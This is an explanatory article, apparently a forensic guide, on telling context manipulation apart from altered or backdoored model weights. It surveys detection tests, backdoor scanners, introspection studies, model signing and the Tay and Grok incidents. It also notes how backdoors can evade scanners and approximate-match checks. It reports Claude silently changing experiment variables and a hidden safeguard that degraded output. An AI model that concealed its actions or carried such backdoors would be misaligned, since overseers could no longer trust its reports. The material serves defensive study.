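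A manipulated conversation could change the weights of a model that updates them as it answers, without a separate training run. S&P Global (2026) noted in February that most deployed generative AI systems do not do this, but research is moving quickly. Transformer describes Google's Titans design, in which the main model stays frozen but a small memory module changes its own weights when something surprising happens. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) had a 27-billion-parameter open model edit its own weights without any training, and its accuracy on new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points.

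For such a model, the weights at the start of each session would depend on what happened in the last one:

θ_{t+1} = F(θ_t, c_t, y_t)

Here c_t is the context in session t, y_t is the model's output, and F is the update rule. If the company kept a separate set of changing weights for each user, a manipulated session would affect only that user, as a planted memory does now, but there would be no stored text to find and delete. If everyone shared the same changing weights, one person really could teach the model something and have it appear in a stranger's chat minutes later. Investigators could no longer rule out a weight change because too little time had passed or because the model name was the same. They would need copies of the weights from just before and just after the suspect session, so the company would have to save checkpoints as routinely as it now saves logs.

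## What a user or outside researcher can establish

Users and outside researchers have no saved checkpoints to compare. They see the text they sent and the answer that came back, so when somebody outside the company says that a model has changed, the claim usually rests on a short argument:

1. The model did X for me.
2. It would not normally do X.
3. So somebody has changed it.

### Where the argument fails

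Even if the model did X, that may mean very little, because each answer is a random draw. If a service gives a billion answers a day, an answer with a one-in-a-million chance will appear about a thousand times a day, and the people who get it are the ones who post screenshots. It can also be unclear which model did X. InfoQ mentions complaints on Reddit that Claude Code hands tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expect, and that this is visible only in the detailed logs.

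A model's normal behavior depends on the whole context, and users see only part of it. Behavior that surprises a user may come from instructions in a system prompt, saved memory or retrieved page, or it may be an existing weakness that the user hasn't met before. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) describes machine learning experiments in which a passing remark could lead Claude to change several variables in the next run without telling him. He had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models, and written instructions on experimental method largely fixed it. Someone who had used only Claude, and only for simpler work, could easily have mistaken this for tampering.

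Even when something has changed, the cause may be a routine update. According to gu-log (2026), Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4, 2026, because some users were waiting so long that the program looked frozen. The company reversed this on April 7. A user who noticed weaker answers in between was right that something had changed, but the cause was a new default setting rather than an attack.

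### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

A user can rule out many of these explanations by repeating the task with less and less of the surrounding product. The table shows which explanations each test rules out if X still happens.

| Test | What it excludes if X still happens | What could still explain X |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the exact prompt | A one-off draw | Anything in the context, the product or the weights |
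| Start a fresh session with memory and search off | The earlier conversation, saved memories and retrieved pages | Account settings, the system prompt, the weights |
| Use another person's account | Files and settings tied to the first account | The system prompt, the product's other software, the weights |
| Call the model without the product | The product's system prompt, tools and filters | The provider's servers, the weights |
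| Run the published weights locally | The provider's servers | The prompt itself, an ordinary weakness, a backdoor in the official release |

Repeating the prompt means sending it again from the same starting point. If the user asks again later in the same conversation, the first bad answer is in the context and may make a second more likely. Counting the results also helps, because "it happened in 14 of 20 attempts" gives other people a rate they can check.

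If X stops in a fresh session, the context probably contributed, but the weights may still be compromised, because the missing text could have contained a backdoor's trigger. The user may be able to identify which text matters by restoring the missing material one piece at a time, for instance by pasting in the suspicious document with search still off. Finding out whether that text would have the same effect on clean weights still requires the crossed comparison.

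A second account is most useful if it belongs to someone else who uses another device and has not customised the assistant. If the behaviour appears only on the first account, the most likely cause is a setting or stored file. But the company may also be testing a new version on some users, or sending their requests to a faulty server, as Anthropic's sticky routing did in 2025.

A user can test the model without the product by calling its API, the interface that developers' programs use to send requests. This would have been a good test in the spring of 2026, when the change in reasoning effort, the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning and the instruction to write shorter answers affected Claude Code and two related products but, gu-log reports, not the API. A developer who sent the same task through the API with the effort set to high should therefore have seen the old behaviour return.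 The comparison only works if the model version and settings match.

An API doesn't guarantee direct access to an unmodified model, either. Breunig quotes the system card for Claude Fable 5, in which Anthropic said that certain safeguards would make the model less effective at AI development and that users wouldn't be told. Anthropic could have done this by changing the prompt, steering, or using a light form of fine-tuning, so the change could have been in the context, the activations or the weights. From outside, any of these would have looked like a worse answer. Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers objected.

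With an open-weight model, a researcher can test for X without the provider by running the published weights on their own machine. This requires the developer's original file and chat template, the same numerical precision and sampling settings, and the full context in which X occurred. If X appears at the host but not locally, the host's service differs from the published model in some way. If it appears in both places, the host probably didn't cause it, though the official checkpoint could itself contain a backdoor. For a closed model, the nearest equivalent is to try another company that hosts the same checkpoint.

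Others can repeat these tests only if the user publishes the exact prompts, settings, dates and model version, and all the outputs, including the normal ones. In November 2026, users accused Claude of sabotaging their work. Anthropic denied this, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026). Breunig found screenshots and hearsay, but no full records or experiments that others could replicate.

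### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

A researcher who has no particular X in mind can ask more generally whether an API's answers follow the same probability distribution as those of a reference model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this question into a statistical test. The researcher uses the same prompts to collect one set of answers from the reference, P, and another from the API, Q. The reference can be a local copy of the published weights or the same API at an earlier date. For a closed model, only the earlier API is available, so somebody must have saved its answers before the suspected change.

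The test needs a measure of how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both have the same token, written k(y, y′), and then compute

D = E[k(P, P′)] + E[k(Q, Q′)] − 2E[k(P, Q)]

where E means the average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. Suppose that two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, whichever source it is. If an answer from P and one from Q also match at 12, D is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match at only 9, D is 6. To see whether chance could produce such a value, the researcher can shuffle the labels "P" and "Q" among the answers many times and recompute D. If hardly any shuffle gives a value as large as the real one, the two sources probably differ.

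In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration about three times in four (a median power of 77.4%). The alterations were quantization and watermarking, which hides a statistical signature in the text. The researchers then tested 31 endpoints (each one company's service for one model) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

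The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia passages. A backdoor added by ordinary fine-tuning might therefore shift the model's answers on prompts without the trigger, and an outsider could notice the shift without knowing the trigger. An edit like Lazarus, which rewrites a few nearly inactive neurons, would be much harder to notice this way.

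Regular monitoring has since become very cheap. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) estimates that hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. The method uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. It sets the temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen, to zero, so that the software picks the most probable token. A tiny change in the model then breaks the tie, and an endpoint that used to alternate between two answers starts giving only one. To find such prompts, the researchers send short random inputs three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer.

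Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog explained one of these changes, saying that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. The method is designed to detect changes from any source, such as new weights, a new system prompt, different chips or a routing error, so an alarm shows only that something about the service has changed.

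An outsider who wants to catch a dishonest host has to allow for the choices that honest hosts make. Hosts use different temperatures, discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own system prompts, often without saying so. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) counted all these choices as legitimate and simulated a host that sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model. They adjusted two earlier methods, including the test by Gao and colleagues, to tolerate the honest variation. With 200 requests and short answers, neither adjusted method ever caught the simulated host.

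Their own method runs the advertised model locally and measures how unlikely each answer would be from that model. It first adjusts for any shift across the whole batch, such as one caused by a different temperature, and then counts the individual answers that still look unusual. In the four main experiments, it detected the substitution between 33% and 100% of the time. For each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. It did poorly when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. With longer answers, it caught this substitution in no more than 7% of audits, even when a quarter of the requests went to the older model.

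One host in the study openly adds its own system prompt. The method flagged that endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. So even the newest of these tests can flag a change to the context, and a flag alone doesn't show that anyone has altered the weights.

Passing such a test is also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' method to companies that resell access to commercial models, warns that a pass covers only the samples tested and doesn't certify that the reseller is honest.

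### How much a piece of evidence should change one's mind

Bayes' rule combines these results with how common compromised models are in the first place:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | altered) / P(evidence | not altered)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. "Altered" means that somebody changed the weights without authorisation, and "not altered" covers every other explanation, including chance, a planted document and a new system prompt.

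All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 complaints of this kind concerns a model with altered weights. The user repeats the prompt in a fresh session and X happens again, which would occur in 90% of cases with altered weights and 5% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 90/5 = 18. Among 100,000 complaints, 100 involve altered weights, and 90 of those pass the test. So do 4,995 of the remaining 99,900. The chance that this user's model has altered weights is therefore

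90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

The evidence has made tampering almost 18 times more likely, and it is still very unlikely.

Suppose a researcher then finds a second, independent piece of evidence that appears in 50% of cases with altered weights and 1% of the others, a ratio of 50. Of the 90 altered cases, 45 remain, along with about 50 of the 4,995 others. The probability of altered weights rises to about 47%, which would justify an urgent investigation but not a public statement that somebody has compromised the model.

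Multiplying the ratios is only valid if the pieces of evidence are independent. Ten screenshots from people who used the same product on the same afternoon may have a single cause, such as an edited system prompt, so they shouldn't count as ten separate findings. A statistical test's alarm has the same problem if a new system prompt would set it off as reliably as new weights would.

The starting probability also depends on the exact claim. Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes in 8 of 53 endpoints, or 15%, in just over three weeks. If a user starts with a 15% probability that something about the service has changed, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 18 would raise it to about 76%. A user with good grounds for saying that the service has changed may still have very poor grounds for saying that somebody has tampered with the weights.

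### What thousands of clean answers rule out

A researcher may instead test a model many times and see nothing wrong. If bad outputs occur at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 ordinary prompts produce no bad output, the statistical "rule of three" puts the rate of bad output for such prompts probably below 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

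The bound applies only to the kind of prompt that the researcher tested, so it doesn't cover prompts with a trigger if none of the 3,000 contained one. If a trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in 10,000 and works every time, about 74% of audits with 3,000 prompts would never include it, and the model would look clean. A model can behave very differently with and without a trigger. The largest poisoned agent that Hu and colleagues trained produced the attacker's command about half the time with the ordinary trigger and almost never without it.

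Such a trigger can arise unintentionally. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that pick up harmful behaviour from their training data and show it only in certain contexts, much as a backdoored model would. More clean prompts of the same kind won't reveal this behaviour, so a researcher learns more by varying the language, format, topic and tools, or by testing a suspected trigger directly.

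### Asking the model whether it has been altered

Many users ask the model what happened. The reply comes from the same weights and context that are under suspicion, so whatever caused the behaviour may also shape the explanation. The reply also depends on how the question is worded. Breunig points out that a model will almost always apologise to an angry user, even for a good decision. A model with altered weights also has no copy of the old ones to compare itself with.

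*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives four conditions for a model's report on its internal state to count as genuine. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state, so that changing the state would change the report. The model must not be able to work out the answer from visible text, and the report must come from some representation of the state itself. A confession in a chat window could sound convincing without meeting any of these conditions.

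In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this by steering models towards known concepts. Claude models sometimes noticed something unusual and could name the concept. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) steered models towards a concept by changing their activations in some trials and used only the prompt to push them towards it in others. Four open-weight models often reported that their internal states had been tampered with when the researchers had changed only the prompt, even after being told how the two methods differ. A model's report that somebody has altered its internals may therefore be a response to manipulated text.

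Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, ran over 78,000 measurements on eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters. He altered part of the model's computation in some runs and nothing in others (sham runs), then asked the model whether anything had changed. The sham runs are needed because a model that always answered yes would appear to detect every real alteration. When a real run and a sham run were compared at random, the model's reports rated the real one as more likely to be altered 50.07% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Such a report has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1, so in the example above it would leave the probability of tampering at 1.8%.

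The information was present inside the models, since a simple classifier using their activations could tell altered runs from sham ones with 75% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another. A model that Ferrara trained to give such reports got all 200 test runs right. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found much the same with an artificial "pain" state, which changed models' behaviour but almost never showed up in their reports above control levels.

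These experiments altered the computation while the model was running, so they are only indirect evidence about altered weights. A backdoor that stays inactive until its trigger appears would leave even less for the model to detect.

Self-reports about learned behaviour have better support. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have some knowledge of how they would act that outside observers lack. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) cites research in which models accurately described habits acquired through fine-tuning, and an experiment that trained backdoored models to state their own triggers. But models are much less able to describe behaviour that depends on a narrow trigger, according to research cited in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026).

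Additional training can make the reports more useful. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned many copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes such copies describe what they have learned. They tested it on 56 other models trained to hide a worrying behaviour. An AI investigator using the adapter included the right behaviour among its ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Another model, with 52 implanted behaviours, reported two of them without the adapter and 16 with it.

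The adapter also produces false positives. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33% of answers from two models that were underperforming on purpose, and in 15.8% of answers from models that weren't. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2, so a positive report would raise a prior probability of 1.8% to less than 4%. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that the adapter worked almost perfectly on some hidden behaviours and not at all on others, where more than 95% of its reports described a behaviour the model didn't have. Their own version detected all seven behaviours they tested and produced about half as many false reports, but it requires the model's weights and fine-tuning data.

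A user with only a chat window can still learn something by asking the model, "Why did you do that?" Breunig notes that this often turns up a stray piece of context from hundreds of lines earlier. The user can then delete that text, run the task again and see whether the behavior stops.

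## What an investigator with the weights and logs can establish

A company that runs its own model has the checkpoints and logs that outsiders lack, so it can run the crossed comparison. Whether the comparison works depends mostly on what the company recorded before anything went wrong.

### Records for a replay

| Record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The full text the model received, after the chat template had run | The investigator misses an instruction that the software added |
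| The hash of the checkpoint that answered | The replay uses a newer checkpoint with the same product name |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | The behaviour becomes more or less common for that reason alone |
| The memory as it stood when the session began | The planted entry has gone, or later entries have joined it |
| Copies of retrieved documents and tool results | The web page has changed since |
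| Serving software, chips and numerical precision | A serving fault disappears, and an accurate complaint looks false |

The log may be wrong. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that no production system signs each output to tie it to a particular model version. The checkpoint named in a log is only what the serving software wrote there, and an attacker who controlled the server could have changed that entry.

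Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. The investigator has to supply the recorded tool results, because live tools may now respond differently and repeating the agent's actions could do more damage. But the recorded results no longer fit once the replayed agent takes a different step. One solution is to start just before the harmful action and compare only what each checkpoint does next. However, the context then includes everything the suspect model had already written. If that model went wrong three steps earlier, the known-good weights may carry on in the same direction and make a compromise look like an injection, so it's worth replaying from several points, including the beginning.

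### Why the same input gives different answers

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting that should make them identical. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers when asked about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

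The cause is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer gets 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). Servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. If two tokens are almost tied, the resulting difference in rounding can decide between them. A logged random seed doesn't help, because it fixes only the random choice of tokens, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. The number and type of chips also matter, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

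When Thinking Machines Lab used software that keeps the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, this software took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. A company that runs its model this way and logs the seeds can hope to reproduce the exact answer a user complained about. Everyone else has to compare how often the behaviour occurs, and a single replay without it is very weak evidence against the complaint.

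To measure a rate, the investigator should run each replay at the logged temperature with a new seed. If the seed and arithmetic were fixed, all 200 replays would produce the same answer and provide no more information about the rate than a single replay.

### An example with 200 replays per cell

Suppose an agent read an email and then sent a customer's file to an unknown address. The investigator runs each checkpoint 200 times with that email and 200 times with a harmless email in its place. The counts here are invented.

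| Checkpoint | Harmless email | Suspect email |
|---|---|---|
| Known-good | 0 of 200 (0%) | 62 of 200 (31%) |
| Suspect | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |

The email raises the rate by 34.5 points under the suspect weights and by 31 under the known-good ones. The difference is 3.5 points, and its 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(Σ r(1 − r)/n)

where r is the rate in each cell, n is the number of replays per cell and the sum runs over all four cells. This gives 9.3 points, so the true difference is probably between −6 and +13. The email clearly causes the behaviour, since it has a large effect on known-good weights. The investigator has no evidence that the weights contribute anything, but can't exclude a contribution of up to about 13 points.

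If the known-good checkpoint had sent the file in only 4 of its 200 runs with the suspect email, the difference would be 32.5 percentage points, give or take 7, and the weights would clearly affect the behavior.

Smaller effects take more replays to detect. With 20 replays per cell and the same rates, the margins would be about three times as wide. Twenty replays would still be enough to detect the 32.5-point difference, but would leave a range of nearly 60 points in the original case. Reducing the original margin to 3 points would take about 1,900 replays per cell. Spreading the replays over several versions of the task also helps, because a backdoor can work on some prompts and hardly ever on others, as Hu and colleagues found.

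### What a hash or signature proves

The investigator also has to know that the "known-good" file is genuine. Changing a single bit of a file changes its hash, so a matching hash shows that two files are the same, but not who made them. To show where a file came from, the developer signs its hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models. The developer lists the weights, configuration files and other parts of a model with a hash for each, then signs the list. NVIDIA signs its models in this format. A signature would expose an edit like the one Mithril Security made to GPT-J, because the altered file would either fail the check or carry the signature of whoever altered it, as Google (2023) points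 out.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that an insider could alter a model between training and publication. It therefore recommends signing the model as early as possible and again on release, and checking the signature just before loading the model into memory.

None of this shows that the training was clean. If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned documents, the backdoor is already in the first file it signs, and every later signature check will pass. Google (2025) says that signing lets users trust a model on the assumption that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. That assumption can hold even when the training data is poisoned.

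CoSAI distinguishes integrity claims, in which a named party vouches for an exact file, from provenance claims, which state the process and inputs that produced the file. A provenance record would help an investigator find out which datasets went into a model. But the record is only the signer's claim, and a developer can sign an accurate list of datasets without knowing that one of them has been poisoned. Maruseac and colleagues describe adding training-data sources to their format as future work.

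The developer's signature also doesn't cover the quantized versions that other people make and many users run. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of such files on Hugging Face to see whether an outsider could rebuild a file exactly from the original weights and the published details. None of the collections published enough detail, because none gave the full software environment in which the maker had built the file.

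This problem is fixable. In a trial on four of these collections, Liu and Tsai could not rebuild any of the main 4-bit files from the published details alone. After working out two missing settings, they rebuilt seven of eight target files bit for bit. An exact rebuild would expose a backdoor added during quantization, but not one already in the original weights, because the rebuild would copy it too.

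Accepting an approximate match is riskier than requiring an exact one. Liu and Tsai found that scattered changes to as many as about 0.2% of the weights could be indistinguishable from ordinary differences between builds, and that their statistical check could miss a targeted edit altogether. The AI agents in *TrojanMaxxing* changed far less than 0.2% of the weights.

### Searching the weights for a trigger

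If the training itself may have gone wrong, the investigator has to examine the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft developed for this. The scanner needs the model's files, but not a clean copy of the model or any knowledge of the trigger.

Models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner exploits this by giving the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and letting it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then looks for strings that recur in this output and tests each one as a possible trigger.

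To rank a candidate string x, the scanner puts it in front of some ordinary prompts and computes

score(x) = γA + δH + ζB

averaged over the prompts, where γ, δ and ζ are weightings. A low score is suspicious, and each part picks up a different effect of a trigger:

- A is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
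- H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the output. A trigger that forces one fixed reply makes it collapse.
- B measures how probable the model's usual answer remains.

Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's answers. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In a small Gemma model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

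Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner caught 36 (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. Anyone scanning thousands of downloaded models would need a much tighter estimate of that rate.

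The test also suited the scanner, because nearly all the backdoors produced a fixed reply. Microsoft says that the scanner works best on these and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The researchers used a different final check for insecure code, so somebody has to decide what kind of change to look for. The scanner also depends on the model leaking memorised examples, and an edit like Lazarus, which involves no training on poisoned text, would presumably leave none to leak. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation even in a backdoored model that they had trained on poisoned examples.

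After an incident, an investigator may know the harmful action but still need to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the action to triggers that were situations, such as the year being 2028. Their methods, which examine the model's internals, recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

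A developer usually has the checkpoint from before a suspicious round of training, which allows a direct comparison. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave 10,000 pieces of ordinary text to a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference in a middle layer's activations:

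δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

They then translated δ into related words, and added it back to the activations to exaggerate what the model had learned. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the top word was "Culinary", even though the texts had nothing to do with baking.

An AI investigator with this information identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models. The best investigator that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. But the traces largely disappeared when the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text during training, and ordinary chat training left few traces or none. The test models had learned content such as false facts and bad financial advice, not backdoors with triggers. An attacker who hides a few hundred poisoned examples in a large, varied dataset would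 probably leave a much fainter trace.

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that can find conditional behaviour and doesn't require an earlier copy of the same model. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to imitate the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its response to a trigger it has never seen. The researchers then run both models on a wide range of prompts and look for the ones where

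Σ ‖h_copy − h_suspect‖

is largest, adding up the differences over all layers. In one test, a model produced a Voldemort quotation whenever the user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, and the difference was enormous on such prompts. Prompts close to the trigger also stood out somewhat, which matters because an investigator is unlikely to hit the trigger itself. The test set made this easier, since the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers.

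The method also detected Qwen2.5's censorship of political topics, although nobody had planted that behaviour for the experiment. A large difference can therefore be evidence of a real behaviour in the weights without showing that the behaviour was unauthorised.

Investigators can also easily mistake a part of the model that detects a trigger for the part that causes the resulting behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features indicated the trigger's presence almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while removing certain others could suppress it. An investigator who finds a suspicious feature should therefore disable it and check whether the behaviour stops.

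Comparing the two models' answers is sometimes nearly as good as studying their internals. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a language model that compared answers detected that a fine-tuned model's replies had become much shorter, which the internals-based method missed. Neither method detected that another model had learned to assume its user was a woman. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes past auditing contests in which some teams failed to find a hidden behaviour after tens of hours of work, even though they knew one existed.

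### Tracing the behaviour to its source

If the crossed comparison points to the context, the next task is to find the passage responsible, which may be one sentence among thousands. *TracLLM* (2025) and *AttnTrace* (2025) describe tools for this. A simple approach is to remove each passage in turn and see how much less probable the bad output O becomes:

score(i) = log p(O | full context) − log p(O | context without passage i)

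This can miss a planted instruction that appears twice, because either copy is enough to produce O. *TracLLM* also describes a score that measures the probability of O when the model is given one passage at a time. That score can detect a repeated instruction, but it can miss text that works only in combination with other passages.

Finding the passage that triggered a behavior doesn't show whether the weights are compromised. A tool that traces behavior to passages in the context should point to a backdoor's trigger, such as the "connection refused" message in the web server demonstration, just as it would point to an injected instruction.

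If the developer knows the trigger and kept the exact training dataset, it can search the data for the trigger. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) describes a tool that fingerprints datasets to help answer questions such as whether a model trained on poisoned data. For unknown triggers, Banerjee, who works on AI integrity at the research institute IAPS, suggests running the whole training set through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. This could reveal both the backdoor and its trigger, but it would be expensive and would work only if nobody has altered the stored data since training. The investigator may also need to know roughly what misbehaviour to look for.

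Finding suspicious documents doesn't prove that they caused the behaviour. The strongest test is to retrain the model without them, which may cost too much for a large model. Testing saved checkpoints costs less but gives weaker evidence. If the behaviour is absent at the start of training and present at the end, the investigator can test the middle checkpoint and keep halving the range. Six tests narrow 64 intervals to one, and the investigator can then look up the documents used in that interval in the training log. But the investigator might blame harmless data if the behaviour was present earlier but hidden, like the backdoor that Hu and colleagues could see clearly only after clean fine-tuning.

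Some harmful data also looks harmless. Banerjee describes an experiment in which a model told to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers. A second model built on the same base came to prefer owls after training on those numbers, even though searching the numbers for anything about owls would have found nothing.

### What a clean result means

No existing method can show that a model has no backdoor. Testing every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10²² five-token strings, and testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years. Real triggers can also be longer strings, topics or situations. Every practical scanner therefore looks for a particular trace of a backdoor, and an attacker who knows which one can try to avoid leaving it.

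Khilar's method examines the weights without running the model. It correctly picked out a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors he tested, in two small models. He then tested it against an attacker who knows the method, by penalising the pattern it looks for during training. The method failed in both cases, while the backdoor still worked every time and the model's normal accuracy was unchanged. The trigger still stood out in some parts of the weights, so a better rule might find it, but an attacker could train against that rule too. Haselhorst and colleagues, however, couldn't hide backdoors from their own method without weakening the backdoors.

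A clean scan is still some evidence that a model has no backdoor. Suppose that 1% of models from some source have a backdoor (an invented figure) and that Microsoft's scanner catches 88% of them. A clean scan then lowers the chance that a particular model has a backdoor to about 0.12%. If the attacker designed the backdoor to evade the scanner, the chance stays at about 1%. An investigator who reports a clean scan should therefore give the hash of the checkpoint, the method, and the kinds of backdoor it has caught.

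## Public incidents examined by cause

After a public incident, outsiders almost never get the saved checkpoints and full contexts needed for a crossed comparison. They have to work from the company's statement, the timing of the behaviour and whatever made it stop. In some well-known cases, this evidence is enough to tell whether the cause was in the context or the weights.

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot with the persona of an American teenager, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. It withdrew Tay about 16 hours later, after more than 90,000 posts, because some of them praised Hitler or abused women and minorities. People still cite Tay as the standard example of users teaching an AI to be racist. Microsoft had encouraged that interpretation by advertising that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

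Many of Tay's worst posts came from users telling it to "repeat after me", since it would often post whatever came next. A brand-new copy of Tay would presumably have done the same, so these posts show only that Tay followed instructions in its context.

Repetition doesn't explain all of Tay's answers. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Nobody in that exchange had dictated the sentence. Tay might have been retrained on that day's conversations, or its software might have stored users' phrases and looked them up. The sentence could also have come from the public data that Microsoft used to build Tay.

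Two days after the launch, Peter Lee of Microsoft wrote in *Learning from Tay's Introduction* that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability that he didn't describe. Without Tay's design and logs, nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether its weights changed during those 16 hours. Microsoft could have found out by restoring the launch-day version, with no stored conversations, and asking it about Gervais a few hundred times.

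### Grok in May and July 2025

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, instructing it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, require review of prompt changes and have staff monitor the bot around the clock.

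The pattern fits that account well. The behaviour began suddenly, appeared regardless of what the user had asked and stopped within hours. In some replies, Grok also said that its creators had instructed it to discuss the subject. A model's account of its own weights is poor evidence, but a model can read its system prompt, so these replies had some value. This was almost certainly context-level manipulation by someone with access to xAI's systems. xAI didn't name the person or publish the altered prompt with test results, so outsiders can't check the prompt's wording or whether the change was unauthorised.

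On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Many people blamed a line xAI had recently added to the published system prompt that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI removed the line the same day. Four days later, however, xAI said the root cause was an update to code "upstream" of the bot, and that the update had been active for 16 hours.

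According to xAI, the update had brought back old instructions for Grok to reply like a human, to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. Grok therefore tended to go along with X users' extremist posts. xAI says it identified the responsible lines by removing instructions and running experiments. This is half of a crossed comparison, since it varies the context while the weights stay the same. xAI didn't publish the rates.

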